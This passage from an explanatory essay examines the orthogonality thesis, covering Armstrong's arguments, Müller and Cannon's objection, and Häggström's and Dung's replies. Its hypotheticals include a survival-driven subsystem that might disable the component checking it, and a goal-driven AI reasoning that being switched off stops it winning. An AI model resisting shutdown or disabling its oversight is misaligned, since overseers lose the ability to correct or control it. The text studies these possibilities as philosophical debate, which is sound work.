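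Armstrong tries to show both. He grants that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", and sets aside two kinds of goal. The first kind refers to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. The second kind is so complicated that it would cripple the agent, for instance if the agent needed twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. He claims that, with these exceptions, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals. He doesn't claim that an agent's goals and intelligence can vary freely over time, so showing that a mind with a certain goal would soon change or perish doesn't refute his claim.

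Armstrong's case for possibility begins with Hutter's AIXI, an agent that would need unlimited computing power. He imagines asking such an agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the agent could succeed, the machine is possible, even though the agent itself could not exist. Anyone who denies the thesis must say that for some goal this agent would fail, and that a human society would also fail even if it had a million years, huge resources and every reason to try.

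This doesn't quite prove the thesis, because someone who thought a goal was incompatible with intelligence would expect the designer to fail. But they would need to explain why. It is hard to see why the designer could build a brilliant machine that wanted to cure diseases but not one that wanted to make paperclips.

It is harder to establish the thesis for agents that people could build, and Armstrong says his arguments make it more likely there without proving it. He thinks that if people could build human-level AI, they could give it any goal that some human being has had, which is already a wide range. They could widen the range by imitating a threat, since someone with a gun to his head will apply his full intelligence to almost any task, however pointless. Engineers could combine a capable part, whose only goal is to go on existing, with a simple part that checks progress on some other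 goal and erases the capable part if there isn't enough. The system would then work hard for the assigned goal, but the capable part would still have survival as its only goal, and it might look for a way to disable the simple part. On Abel and colleagues' view, whether the combination has the assigned final goal depends on where one draws the boundary around the agent.

Armstrong's argument about oracles matters most for the prediction view. He defines an oracle as a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a decision is likely to lead to. If someone could build one, they could connect it to an agent with ordinary human ability and any goal. The agent would ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal. Armstrong concludes that the combined system would be a superintelligence with that goal, so anyone who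 rejects the orthogonality thesis must deny that anyone could build an oracle.

Those who define intelligence as prediction should find this convincing, since their definition counts an excellent forecaster as highly intelligent, and its forecasts could be used for any purpose. But the combination might be weaker than Armstrong suggests. An agent choosing between two known routes over a mountain would get excellent advice about them, but it might never think to ask about a tunnel. Unless the oracle also proposed options, the system would be superhuman at comparing them but would think of them only as well as a human does.

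Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for superhuman systems. Every human-designed superintelligence might end up with one of a small set of goals, or there might only be large categories of goals that no superintelligence could have. He thinks the first is very unlikely, because designers who wanted a different goal would do all they could to keep it from changing. He repeats an online commentator's question about how well a chess computer would have to play before it started feeding the hungry. He admits his argument is weaker against the second.

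So the thesis isn't trivial, but it is still a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes this from the stronger claim people use to argue that AI is a serious danger, and objects that moving from one to the other exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. We can't infer how likely anyone is to build a brilliant paperclip maximizer from the fact that one could exist. Armstrong would probably accept this, since he thinks the thesis is mainly useful in practice as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

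### Müller and Cannon's objection

The thesis might be true of skill at reaching goals and false of what people usually have in mind when they speak of superintelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this point against the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. They give the argument two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
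2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but that the conclusion doesn't follow because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, which is human intelligence and more of the same kind, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.

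They argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. A system with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do, so the second premise would need new arguments. A system with only instrumental intelligence might be like a chess program, which plays very well but knows nothing about the world outside the board. To be dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game and realize, for instance, that it can't win if somebody switches it off.

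Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can widen its view like the general should stop before asking whether its goal is worth pursuing. They call it "arbitrary" to suppose that a Go program can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but can't think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

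Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program can think about all of these things but may still conclude that some of them are false. More intelligence makes a person less likely to believe that the moon is green cheese. Similarly, if "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", a very intelligent Go program will deny that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. To change its final goal for a better one, the program would need a criterion, and the only one it has is its present goal. A paperclip maximizer would judge a new goal by whether adopting it would produce more paperclips, and would usually reject it.

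Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximizer, along with every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The machine would accept and no longer want paperclips for their own sake. But all of its reasoning up to that point would have served its paperclip goal, which is why Häggström thinks one can treat all intelligence as instrumental.

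Dung answers Müller and Cannon in much the same way, by distinguishing the ability to revise a goal from a motive to do so. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and not want to act on their conclusions.

The objection came up again in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion that Cannon opened. One participant wrote that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it, rejecting Müller and Cannon's reading of the thesis, on which there are some propositions agents cannot consider. Another offered a computable version of AIXI as a clearly superintelligent system that never changes its goal. The reply from Müller and Cannon's side was that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, so it doesn't show that a system which can would keep them. This seems fair. AIXI shows that great instrumental intelligence can exist without reflection,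 which Müller and Cannon had already granted.

The replies by Häggström and Dung work best for a system with a single, definite final goal. People don't seem to have one, and they do change their minds about what matters. Häggström attributes this to a lack of insight into our own final goals, if we have any. When the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more, he answered that if it did, its goal must always have been to make paperclips until something worthier turned up. If every change of mind is explained this way, none could count against the thesis. Häggström admits some circularity here, because he assumes that stable final goals are possible.

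He thinks the thesis would be in trouble if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that whoever knows them must act on them. He doubts that they are. Dung argues that even the strongest version of the third claim would be little comfort. Its defenders hold that someone who says killing is wrong but feels no reluctance to kill isn't sincerely judging it wrong. They can say the same about a murderous superintelligence, so their claim doesn't rule one out.

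Müller and Cannon think a system with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, so they don't claim that AI is safe. They also admit that they may have missed a better version of the argument.

There are also possibilities between their view and Häggström's. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures a superintelligence's goal as a point that may move as the superintelligence revises the goal, and asks where the point could come to rest. It could rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the three moral claims are right. The number of resting places could also be somewhere in between, with some goals surviving any amount of reflection and others not. A participant in Cannon's discussion suggested that an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist might both become far more intelligent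 without changing which country they prefer, while a meat-eater who believed in universal compassion might have to give up one or the other.
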